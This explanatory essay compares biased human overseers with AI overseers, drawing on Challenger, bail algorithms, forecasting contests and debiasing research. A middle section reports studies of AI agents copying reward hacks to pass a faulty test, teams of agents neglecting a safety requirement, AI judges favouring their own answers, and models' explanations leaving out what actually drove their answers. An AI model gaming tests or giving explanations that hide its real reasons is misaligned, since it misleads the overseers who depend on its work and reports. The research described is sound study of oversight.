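The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joint. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at temperatures below 12 °C. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation.

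The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared the temperature of the joints on earlier flights with the damage to the O-rings:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage to O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 °C or below | 4 | 4 |
| About 19 °C or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The engineers had instead concentrated on the damaged flights, which showed no clear pattern because some had taken place in warm weather. The commission, however, already knew that cold was to blame when it chose where to divide the flights.

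The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in a 1996 book that the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger had begun years earlier. Engineers first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981. They studied it, decided that the joint could tolerate that much, and flew again. When worse damage appeared, they went through the same process and accepted that too. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It resembles escalation of commitment, but it can happen without anyone defending an earlier mistake, because each approval followed NASA's rules and seemed reasonable given the one before.

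Successful flights made the damage seem less dangerous than it was. If each launch had a 3% chance of disaster, 24 launches in a row would still succeed about 48% of the time. A record that good is therefore weak evidence that the risk was much below 3%.

Vaughan and the commission disagree about why Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation. The commission found that they did it to accommodate a major customer. Vaughan thought that people at NASA and Thiokol sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, and that the engineers couldn't supply the numerical proof their profession demanded. Both could be right, because a contractor who wanted to keep a customer might sincerely have found the evidence against launching too weak. In the auditing experiments, people with a stake in a conclusion came to believe it privately.

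### Which biases the record supports

| Case | Bias the record supports | What explains as much or more |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | None clearly | Unreliable satellites, other evidence, further checks above him |
| NORAD, 1979 and 1980 | None clearly | Faulty equipment and poor test arrangements, then good cross-checks |
| B-59, 1962 | None, since the accounts conflict | Heat, isolation and explosions |
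| Vincennes, 1988 | Fitting data to an expected attack | Combat stress, lack of time, poor displays |
| Patriot, 2003 | Perhaps automation bias | Software criteria, missing communications, training |
| Challenger, 1986 | Motivated reasoning, if the commission is right | Years of accepted damage, poorly presented data |

The Vincennes incident is the clearest case of biased judgement, but it may not have been motivated reasoning. The crew expected the aircraft to be hostile but had no obvious wish for it to be. Researchers also have difficulty separating desire from prior belief.

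Rationalisation is harder to find in the record, because investigators rarely know what people believed before they acted. Organisations did give convenient explanations afterwards. The Pentagon first announced that Flight 655 had been descending outside its air corridor, and had to correct this weeks later. Petrov thought that investigators wanted to blame him rather than admit that the satellites had entered service too early. Sagan complained that American officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician. But such explanations may not be rationalisations, since an official may be repeating a crew's mistaken report or knowingly protecting his organisation.

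None of these inquiries identified in-group bias as a cause. This is only weak evidence that it played no role, since the US Navy investigated its own officers over the deaths of foreigners. The cases were also all mistakes or feared mistakes. In-group bias should matter more in deliberate misuse, but such cases may never reach an inquiry. If an official approves an illegal search of his party's opponents, the search leaves no wreckage to investigate, and the people who could order an inquiry may be the ones who asked for the search.

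## Would AI systems be less biased overseers than people?

Case histories show how human overseers failed, but not whether a machine would have done better. Researchers can test that when people and a machine judge the same cases and the right answers later become known. They made such comparisons long before modern AI existed.

### Simple rules against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical rules, on matters such as which prisoners would break parole. The rules were often just weighted sums of a few facts, but they did at least as well as the experts in nearly every study. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons in 2000 and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to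 16%. In the few direct comparisons on medical diagnosis, rules have rarely beaten doctors.

Part of the advantage is consistency. A rule gives the same answer to the same facts every time, which removes random variation but not bias. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program consistently rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

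Meehl also described when an expert should overrule a rule. Suppose a rule predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you know he has just broken his leg. The rule doesn't account for broken legs, so you would be right to ignore it. An overseer who overrules a machine is claiming to know a similarly decisive fact that the machine missed, and the research on bail suggests how often such claims are right.

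### Who should get bail?

An American judge at a bail hearing decides whether to release a defendant before trial, largely by predicting whether he will return to court and stay out of trouble. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges in New York City with an algorithm trained on defendants' records. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, explains that such comparisons are difficult mainly because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers could assume that he would have behaved like a released defendant of the same age and record. But the judge may have jailed him for something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo. Researchers would then underestimate the risk of releasing him and overrate an algorithm that would have done so.

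Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency but were assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record, and pick the ten riskiest to jail. Researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

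The algorithm was better than the judges at choosing whom to jail. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk instead of concentrating on the highest-risk defendants. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the algorithm could reduce crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, which suggests that inconsistency caused some of their mistakes.

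But a different algorithm did worse than a judge. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of a scoring tool based on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge and the tool disagreed in 30% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation, and the tool was harsher in about two thirds of those disagreements. Following the tool automatically would have produced more errors than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly by demanding cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though the model dated from 2024 or earlier.

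Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have made good use of facts it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. The others mistook weak predictors for what Meehl called "broken legs", facts that justify overruling a formula. For example, they were more likely to jail people for having an address in another state, which predicted little.

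### Forecasters and bots in 2026

Bail tools are much simpler than current AI systems, which can read the news and weigh evidence that nobody has put into a table. Forecasting contests test that kind of judgement on events that haven't happened yet, so neither side can look up the answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

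The two teams tied in this one contest, but one could still have a modest advantage, because a gap this small with a p-value this high implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. People also took the top four individual places, although they held only six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, arguing that the benchmark is flawed and that AI systems that follow market prices will overreact to news whenever markets do. The company adds that AI models haven't equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters'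 predictions, but its criticism of the benchmark could still be right.

These results make it hard to argue that AI systems weigh evidence too poorly to oversee anything. But an overseer may have to judge work that somebody has designed to pass inspection, a problem forecasters don't face when they predict events such as elections.

### Human-like biases in AI models

AI models learn from human writing, and some of their errors resemble human biases. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then asked for its opinion of him. The opinion it gave shifted towards the essay's position, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts for people, and shifted much further when the researchers had given it an apparent choice of which essay to write. They caution that it is unclear how far this reflects the way people's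 attitudes change.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. The essay was part of the text from which GPT-4o produced its answer, and a system trained to continue text tends to stay consistent with it. The effect of choice is even more doubtful, because the large replication with students found almost none. GPT-4o may have been reproducing decades of textbook claims about people rather than how people behave. The cause may not matter much for oversight, since a model that has just argued for approving a product could be a poor judge of it either way. But a company can delete the essay and ask a fresh copy of the model, which it can't do with an employee.

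Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, found that several models were swayed by positive wording and rationalised at length when they contradicted themselves. There is also some evidence of group favouritism. In 2024 Tiancheng Hu and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had not been trained to follow instructions favoured "we" over "they", as did some that had. This shows that models can imitate the way people write about their groups, but not that a model would excuse a political ally's wrongdoing.

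A model's preference for its own work is a more direct threat to oversight, because companies often use one AI model to check another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites research showing that models used as judges prefer their own answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that this may extend to answers from similar models. As with motivated reasoning in people, this preference alone doesn't prove bias. If a strong model usually writes the better answer, a fair judge would usually choose it, so to detect bias, researchers need cases where they know which answer is right.

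### Explanations that leave out the cause

An AI overseer can write down its reasons for every decision, but those reasons may be as unreliable as a person's. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and almost never mentioned the pattern when they explained their answers. The shoppers who preferred the right-most stockings did much the same when they praised the quality. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

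One great advantage of AI overseers is that their decisions can be rerun to test for bias. A hospital can't do this with a radiologist, but it can give an AI reviewer the same scan in two separate sessions, reverse another system's recommendation in one of them, and see whether the verdict changes. The hospital can then check whether the recommendation influenced the reviewer without relying on the reviewer's own explanation.

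### Agents that copy and agents that look away

Much of the newest research concerns AI agents working in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads between them. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which only cheating code could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Working alone, 7% of agents running one OpenAI model cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

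An accepted cheat shows an agent how to cheat and that cheating gets accepted. Vaid separated these two effects by changing only the label. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a catch rate few human overseers can match. Yet 34% of the agents that saw these cheats also cheated, even though nearly all the examples were labeled "rejected".

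Agents often cited the cheat's acceptance as their reason for copying it. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels, because agents' written reasoning can omit the real cause. The pattern resembles the normalisation of deviance before the Challenger accident, but it was easier to undo. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only their notes, it cheated 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents who had started with an empty record.

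Copying isn't inevitable, either. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copied far more often than an OpenAI one, so it isn't safe to assume that any one company's models are immune.

Teams of agents can also neglect a problem that a single agent would have fixed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one agent or a team of nine write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. The teams' programs generally missed more cases to save money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' programs caught a share of sepsis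 cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, as in Latané and Darley's experiments with bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they found. Accounting for these differences reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. This kind of adjustment can't prove what caused the gap, and it explained less on the news task. The agents were also partly following instructions, since each was assigned its own piece of the program to write. But a hospital that hands oversight to a team of agents could get the same result. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, but combining a written safety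 specification with one agent in charge of safety usually did.

### When two checks miss the same errors

An AI overseer adds little if it misses the same errors as the system it checks. Suppose that two checks each miss a share *p* of errors. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if a miss by one tells you nothing about the other and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is

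*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each check misses 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when *ρ* is 0 but 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. When *ρ* is 0.5, more than half of the errors that get past the first check also get past the second.

Real models' errors are substantially correlated. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows or contradicts. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard statistical formula, the nine are worth only

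9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI systems. That comparison is biased toward people, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct.

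Buying the second model from another company reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Gorbett and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models for signs of whether they treated a claim as true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar errors. A pair of more accurate models can still be safer, because each model makes fewer errors. For example, two models that each miss 2% of cases, with a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, will both miss the same case about 1.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two that each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.3.

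What if the second check is a person? Kohli leaves open whether mixing people and models would make a panel more independent, so the correlations for people below are assumptions. The first check is always a model that misses 10% of errors. (When the two miss different shares, *p* and *q*, the formula becomes *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).)

| Second check | Errors it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Errors both miss |
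|---|---|---|---|
| A similar model | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| A model from another family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| A person who judges independently | 20% | 0 | 2.0% |
| A person who tends to follow the model | 20% | 0.5 | 8.0% |

A person who misses twice as many errors as a second model can therefore be the better second check. In this example, she does better than the similar model as long as the correlation between her misses and the first model's is below about 0.3. But automation bias would raise that correlation, and if she usually defers to the model, she is worse than either machine. Any second check also adds false alarms. If each check wrongly objects to 3% of correct decisions, independently of the other, a hospital that halts a decision whenever either check objects will halt nearly 6% of correct decisions.

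### Reasons to keep a person in charge anyway

Some people think a human should have the final say even where a machine is more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2020) mentions two common reasons, human agency and accountability. A judge who wrongly jails someone may have to explain the decision to a higher court and can lose her reputation or her post, but no punishment would matter to an algorithm.

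Consent is a separate reason to keep human overseers. Citizens have some control over who judges them, through elections or through the politicians who make appointments, but few have agreed to let software decide whether they go to jail. Human overseers may also have to live with the results of their decisions, which gives them a reason to care about getting them right. Petrov, for example, would probably have died in the war he was trying not to start.

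Critics reply that human control over a decision protects no one if it is exercised badly. If a judge overrides an algorithm and jails people who would have returned to court, it is little comfort to them that a human made the mistake. Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable and shifting blame from the agencies that bought them to the staff who operate them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

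The reply is strongest where everyone wants the same thing. A patient wants the scan read correctly and might well consent to whichever reader is more accurate, human or machine. The hospital can be accountable for its choice of reader without a doctor approving every scan. A court could likewise be accountable for its choice of algorithm, but a defendant may reasonably want more than the lowest error rate, such as someone who can hear why his case is unusual. The evidence on overrides suggests, however, that most judges would misuse the freedom to overrule the algorithm.

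When the risk is misuse, an overseer's ability to refuse matters more than its accuracy. If the minister with the phone-tracking system wants to run searches on opposition candidates, an official can refuse, resign or tell a newspaper. Whoever controls an AI overseer can change its instructions, and if every office uses the same model, one change removes the objections in all of them. An official the minister has picked for loyalty protects the candidates no better, and the minister can cite that official's signature if anyone asks who approved the searches.

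## What makes human oversight more reliable?

A minister can weaken a human check by choosing a loyal official to perform it. An organisation that wants the check to work can also start by choosing a suitable person, but most begin by trying to improve the people they already have.

### Training people out of their biases

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether a single training session could reduce people's biases. In one experiment, people either played a detective game for about an hour or watched a 30-minute video. Both the game and the video covered three biases, including confirmation bias, which is favouring information that fits what one already believes. A second experiment used a new game and video about three other biases, including anchoring. The games gave players chances to make biased decisions, feedback on how biased they had been,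 and practice problems.

| Training | Fall in bias scores straight afterwards | Fall after two or three months |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% |

These experiments had no untrained control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. But participants were randomly assigned to play the game or watch the video, and the players generally improved more, which practice at the test can't explain. In the first experiment, people who watched the video were better than the players at recognising the biases in examples but remained more biased themselves, which suggests that knowing about confirmation bias does little to prevent it.

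A bigger worry is that people will forget their training once nobody is testing them for bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 business students in Paris a case modelled on the Challenger launch, without telling them it was connected to the training game. As head of a motor-racing team in the case, each student had to decide whether to race on a cold day. Engine failure was almost certain, but students could see this only by comparing two graphs. Of those who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had. That is a relative fall of about 19%, the figure in the journal's online abstract. The abstract printed in the article gives 29%, which doesn't match these percentages.

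Students had picked their own training dates, and those who trained early also scored higher on a test of reflective thinking, so they may have been better decision makers to begin with. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for this. It was larger among the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, before or after, and who were probably more alike. In that group, 48% of those who had already trained chose to race, compared with 73% of those who had not. Across the whole sample, most of the trained students still chose to race.

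The wider evidence on training to reduce cognitive biases is mixed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) pooled 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers' post about the review, describes the effects as modest even when training worked. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 adequate studies that checked whether the benefits lasted at least two weeks, and only one that checked whether they carried over to different tasks.

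Longer courses may reduce bias more than shorter ones. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports that a semester of training reduced four biases by more than 0.80 standard deviations, for up to 16 months. The training didn't reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Most of this research tests students, so it is unclear whether such training would help a radiologist catch more of a machine's errors.

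### Considering the opposite

Specific instructions reduce bias more than telling people to be fair. In 1984 Lord and Lepper, with Elizabeth Preston, repeated their experiment on capital punishment with new instructions. Participants asked to be as objective and unbiased as possible still judged the study they disagreed with more harshly. Others were asked to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and they judged the two studies about equally.

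Reviewers can guard against selective criticism by asking whether they would have treated the opposite result the same way. For example, a reviewer who retests a tool only when it fails could ask herself whether she would have retested it after a pass. The question makes her apply one standard to both results, but she has to remember to ask it, and she is least likely to when the answer would be unwelcome. A hospital could print the question on its review form, though reviewers who see it a hundred times a week may stop thinking about it.

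### Having to answer for a decision

Kunda and Skitka both described experiments in which people judged more carefully when they expected to have to justify their decisions. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that this happens only under fairly narrow conditions. Before they make up their minds, people have to learn that they will be questioned, because those who have already committed themselves tend to look for a defence. They also must not know what the questioner thinks, because people tend to say what they know the questioner wants to hear. The questioner has to be well informed, care about accuracy, and ask how they decided rather than how things turned out.

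How people expect to be judged can affect escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that business students put less extra money into a failing product when they expected to be judged on how they decided rather than on the result. A manager who will be judged on results has a reason to keep spending, since only a recovery can save her reputation.

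Judging people by results can make them more accurate. Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. They reported in 2017 that those judged on accuracy forecast better than those judged on their methods, and that the gap grew with time. However, forecasters judged on their methods shared more useful knowledge with others.

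The two findings are compatible. A forecaster soon learns whether she was right, and can't rescue a bad forecast by spending more money on it. An overseer of rare disasters may wait decades for a result, and in the meantime a run of good luck will look like skill, as it did before the Challenger accident. Her employer therefore has little choice but to judge her by how she makes decisions. A reviewer of loan applications, whose errors show up within a year or two, could sensibly be judged on both how she decides and how her decisions turn out.

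### Changing what the overseer sees

Many researchers suggest that reviewers should record their own view before they see the machine's, so that the machine's view can't anchor theirs. In the heart-sound trial, however, doctors who judged first did worse once the AI began to fail, so this may not improve accuracy, but it does leave a useful record. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit which found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have agreed with the system or merely deferred to it. Suppose that they had first recorded their own ratings, and that these matched the system's in 70 cases out of 100. They would have followed the system in 25 of the 30 disagreements, and the police force could check how often that was the right decision.

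Planting errors in the material people check is a direct way to measure their attention. Airport X-ray software inserts fictional weapons into images of real luggage at unpredictable times, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. This should help screeners catch real weapons, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later work suggested that rarity mostly makes people quicker to answer "nothing there", rather than worse at seeing. Planted errors should therefore raise false alarms as well as the catch rate.

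Planted errors also help measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If she reports six errors in 1,000 cases, her hospital can't tell whether the system made six or ten. If the hospital plants 50 errors and she catches 40, it can estimate her catch rate at 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and planting helps little where both options are defensible, as at the farming cooperative. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that any measure of good reviewing may stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

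Reviewers also need to know which of an AI's outputs to check most closely. In small workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously. This makes sense if the AI's errors are concentrated in those answers, which someone has to establish by checking a random sample.

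### Adding other people

Discussion can correct individual mistakes when somebody can show that an answer is right. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with a well-known logic puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Someone who solves the puzzle can prove the answer to others. When people worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of small groups.

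When a group can't prove which answer is right and most members lean the same way, discussion tends to make their views more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups of residents from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder residents were more liberal, the Colorado Springs residents were more conservative, and members of each group disagreed less among themselves. A company's safety committee whose members all hope to launch a product may behave more like these groups than like people solving a puzzle with a provable answer.

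Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu and colleagues looked at problems that groups could solve only by combining facts that different members held. Groups were about eight times more likely to find the best answer when every member had all the facts from the start. If just one engineer has seen a worrying reading, putting her on a committee doesn't guarantee that the other members will hear about it. The chair could ask each member to write down their evidence before the meeting.

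A second reviewer who works separately avoids some of these problems. EDPS distinguishes between reviewers who work in sequence, where the second confirms or challenges the first's decision, and reviewers who work in parallel without seeing each other's answers. Parallel review preserves more independence, but it requires two full reviews of every case and someone to settle any disagreements.

Adding a second reviewer may not help if both reviewers gain from the same wrong decision. Jan Schikora reported in 2011 that requiring two people to decide together increased corruption in a laboratory bribery game. The pairs' messages showed that arguments about profit tended to win.

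### Separating approval from profit

Overseers often serve their employer's interests without being told to. EDPS describes experiments in which an AI system advised 1,400 professionals on hiring or lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

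The experiments on auditors suggest that people with a stake in an answer come to believe the one that suits them, so asking them to be honest may not be enough. The best test of changing the stake comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants there (published in 2013). Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did.

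For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They sent other inspectors to repeat some measurements, and in the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The trial changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the plants' control over auditors and how much from the repeated measurements. It also dealt with pollution, which inspectors can measure again, whereas an official's decisions to approve phone-tracking searches are harder to recheck. But it tested professionals with their livelihoods at stake, which few studies of bias do, and it produced a large improvement without training anyone to think differently.

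### Using AI to help the judge

Some overseers will have to judge answers that they couldn't have produced themselves. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that if developers train an AI system by asking people which of its answers are better, its behaviour will depend on how well people judge, and therefore on their biases. One proposed solution was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if true arguments are easier to defend before a human judge than false ones. Irving and Askell suggested testing this with human debaters, because machines couldn't yet argue well enough.

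Scalable oversight refers to methods for judging a more capable system. In a well-known early success, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that people talking to a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. In *Confirmation bias*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 of these attempts to answer factual questions. People who ended up right had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the chatbot, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and people who exchanged none did best.

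Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose a woman takes a test of 100 questions with four options each. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the others, so alone she gets about 55 right. The chatbot gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she relies on it only when she doesn't know the answer, she gets 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right. This is more than she or the chatbot would get alone, even though she never spots a flaw in its reasoning. But if a better chatbot could answer the 40 questions she knows, her help would no longer improve on its score.

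The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern didn't appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and so rarely knew an answer already.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Half also read the model's best case for each option, a simple form of debate that resembles considering the opposite. People who saw both cases got 73% right and the others got 69%. The model alone got 75%, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting its answers.

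The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the chance that each of the two options was right, saw the answer from GPT-4, a later model, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74% (p = 0.19). Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have scored 75%.

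After their research, people were on average more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Is this confirmation bias? It can be reasonable to become more confident after looking for a mistake and finding none. Suppose that a freelancer thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that her research would expose 30% of wrong answers and never discredit a right one. If she finds nothing, her confidence should rise to

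0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 81%

But she should also expose some of the wrong answers. Out of 100 wrong answers, her confidence would fall to zero for 30 and rise to 81% for the other 70, averaging about 57%. Careful research should therefore lower people's average confidence in wrong answers, and useless research should leave it unchanged. Their average confidence rose instead, which suggests they treated finding no contrary evidence as stronger support than it was. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be right.

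The result rests on only 12 wrong answers, and online information about those questions may have been misleading. The guidance was also poor, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions about its wrong answers would help a non-expert find the truth. People also moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research had some value.

Full debates have done better. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people who read a debate between AI systems about a story they hadn't seen picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. But such studies usually compare debate with an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using any such method did better than judges given a leading model's answer.

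### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

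These rules don't apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules in May 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to show compliance were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

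Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that it names only automation bias, when overseers probably have others. It doesn't mention the official who excuses his own party or the engineer who defends the system she chose. They also argue that the provider is the wrong organisation to hold the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, because the bias also depends on workload, motivation and the workplace, which the hospital or police force using the system controls. Those users must assign competent people to oversee the system, but they don't have to enable awareness of the bias.

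The training experiments raise a further doubt, since the video that taught people the most about biases reduced them less than the game did. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the coming standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. A standard could then require a provider to show that reviewers catch errors, rather than that they have read a warning.

### When requiring a human makes things worse

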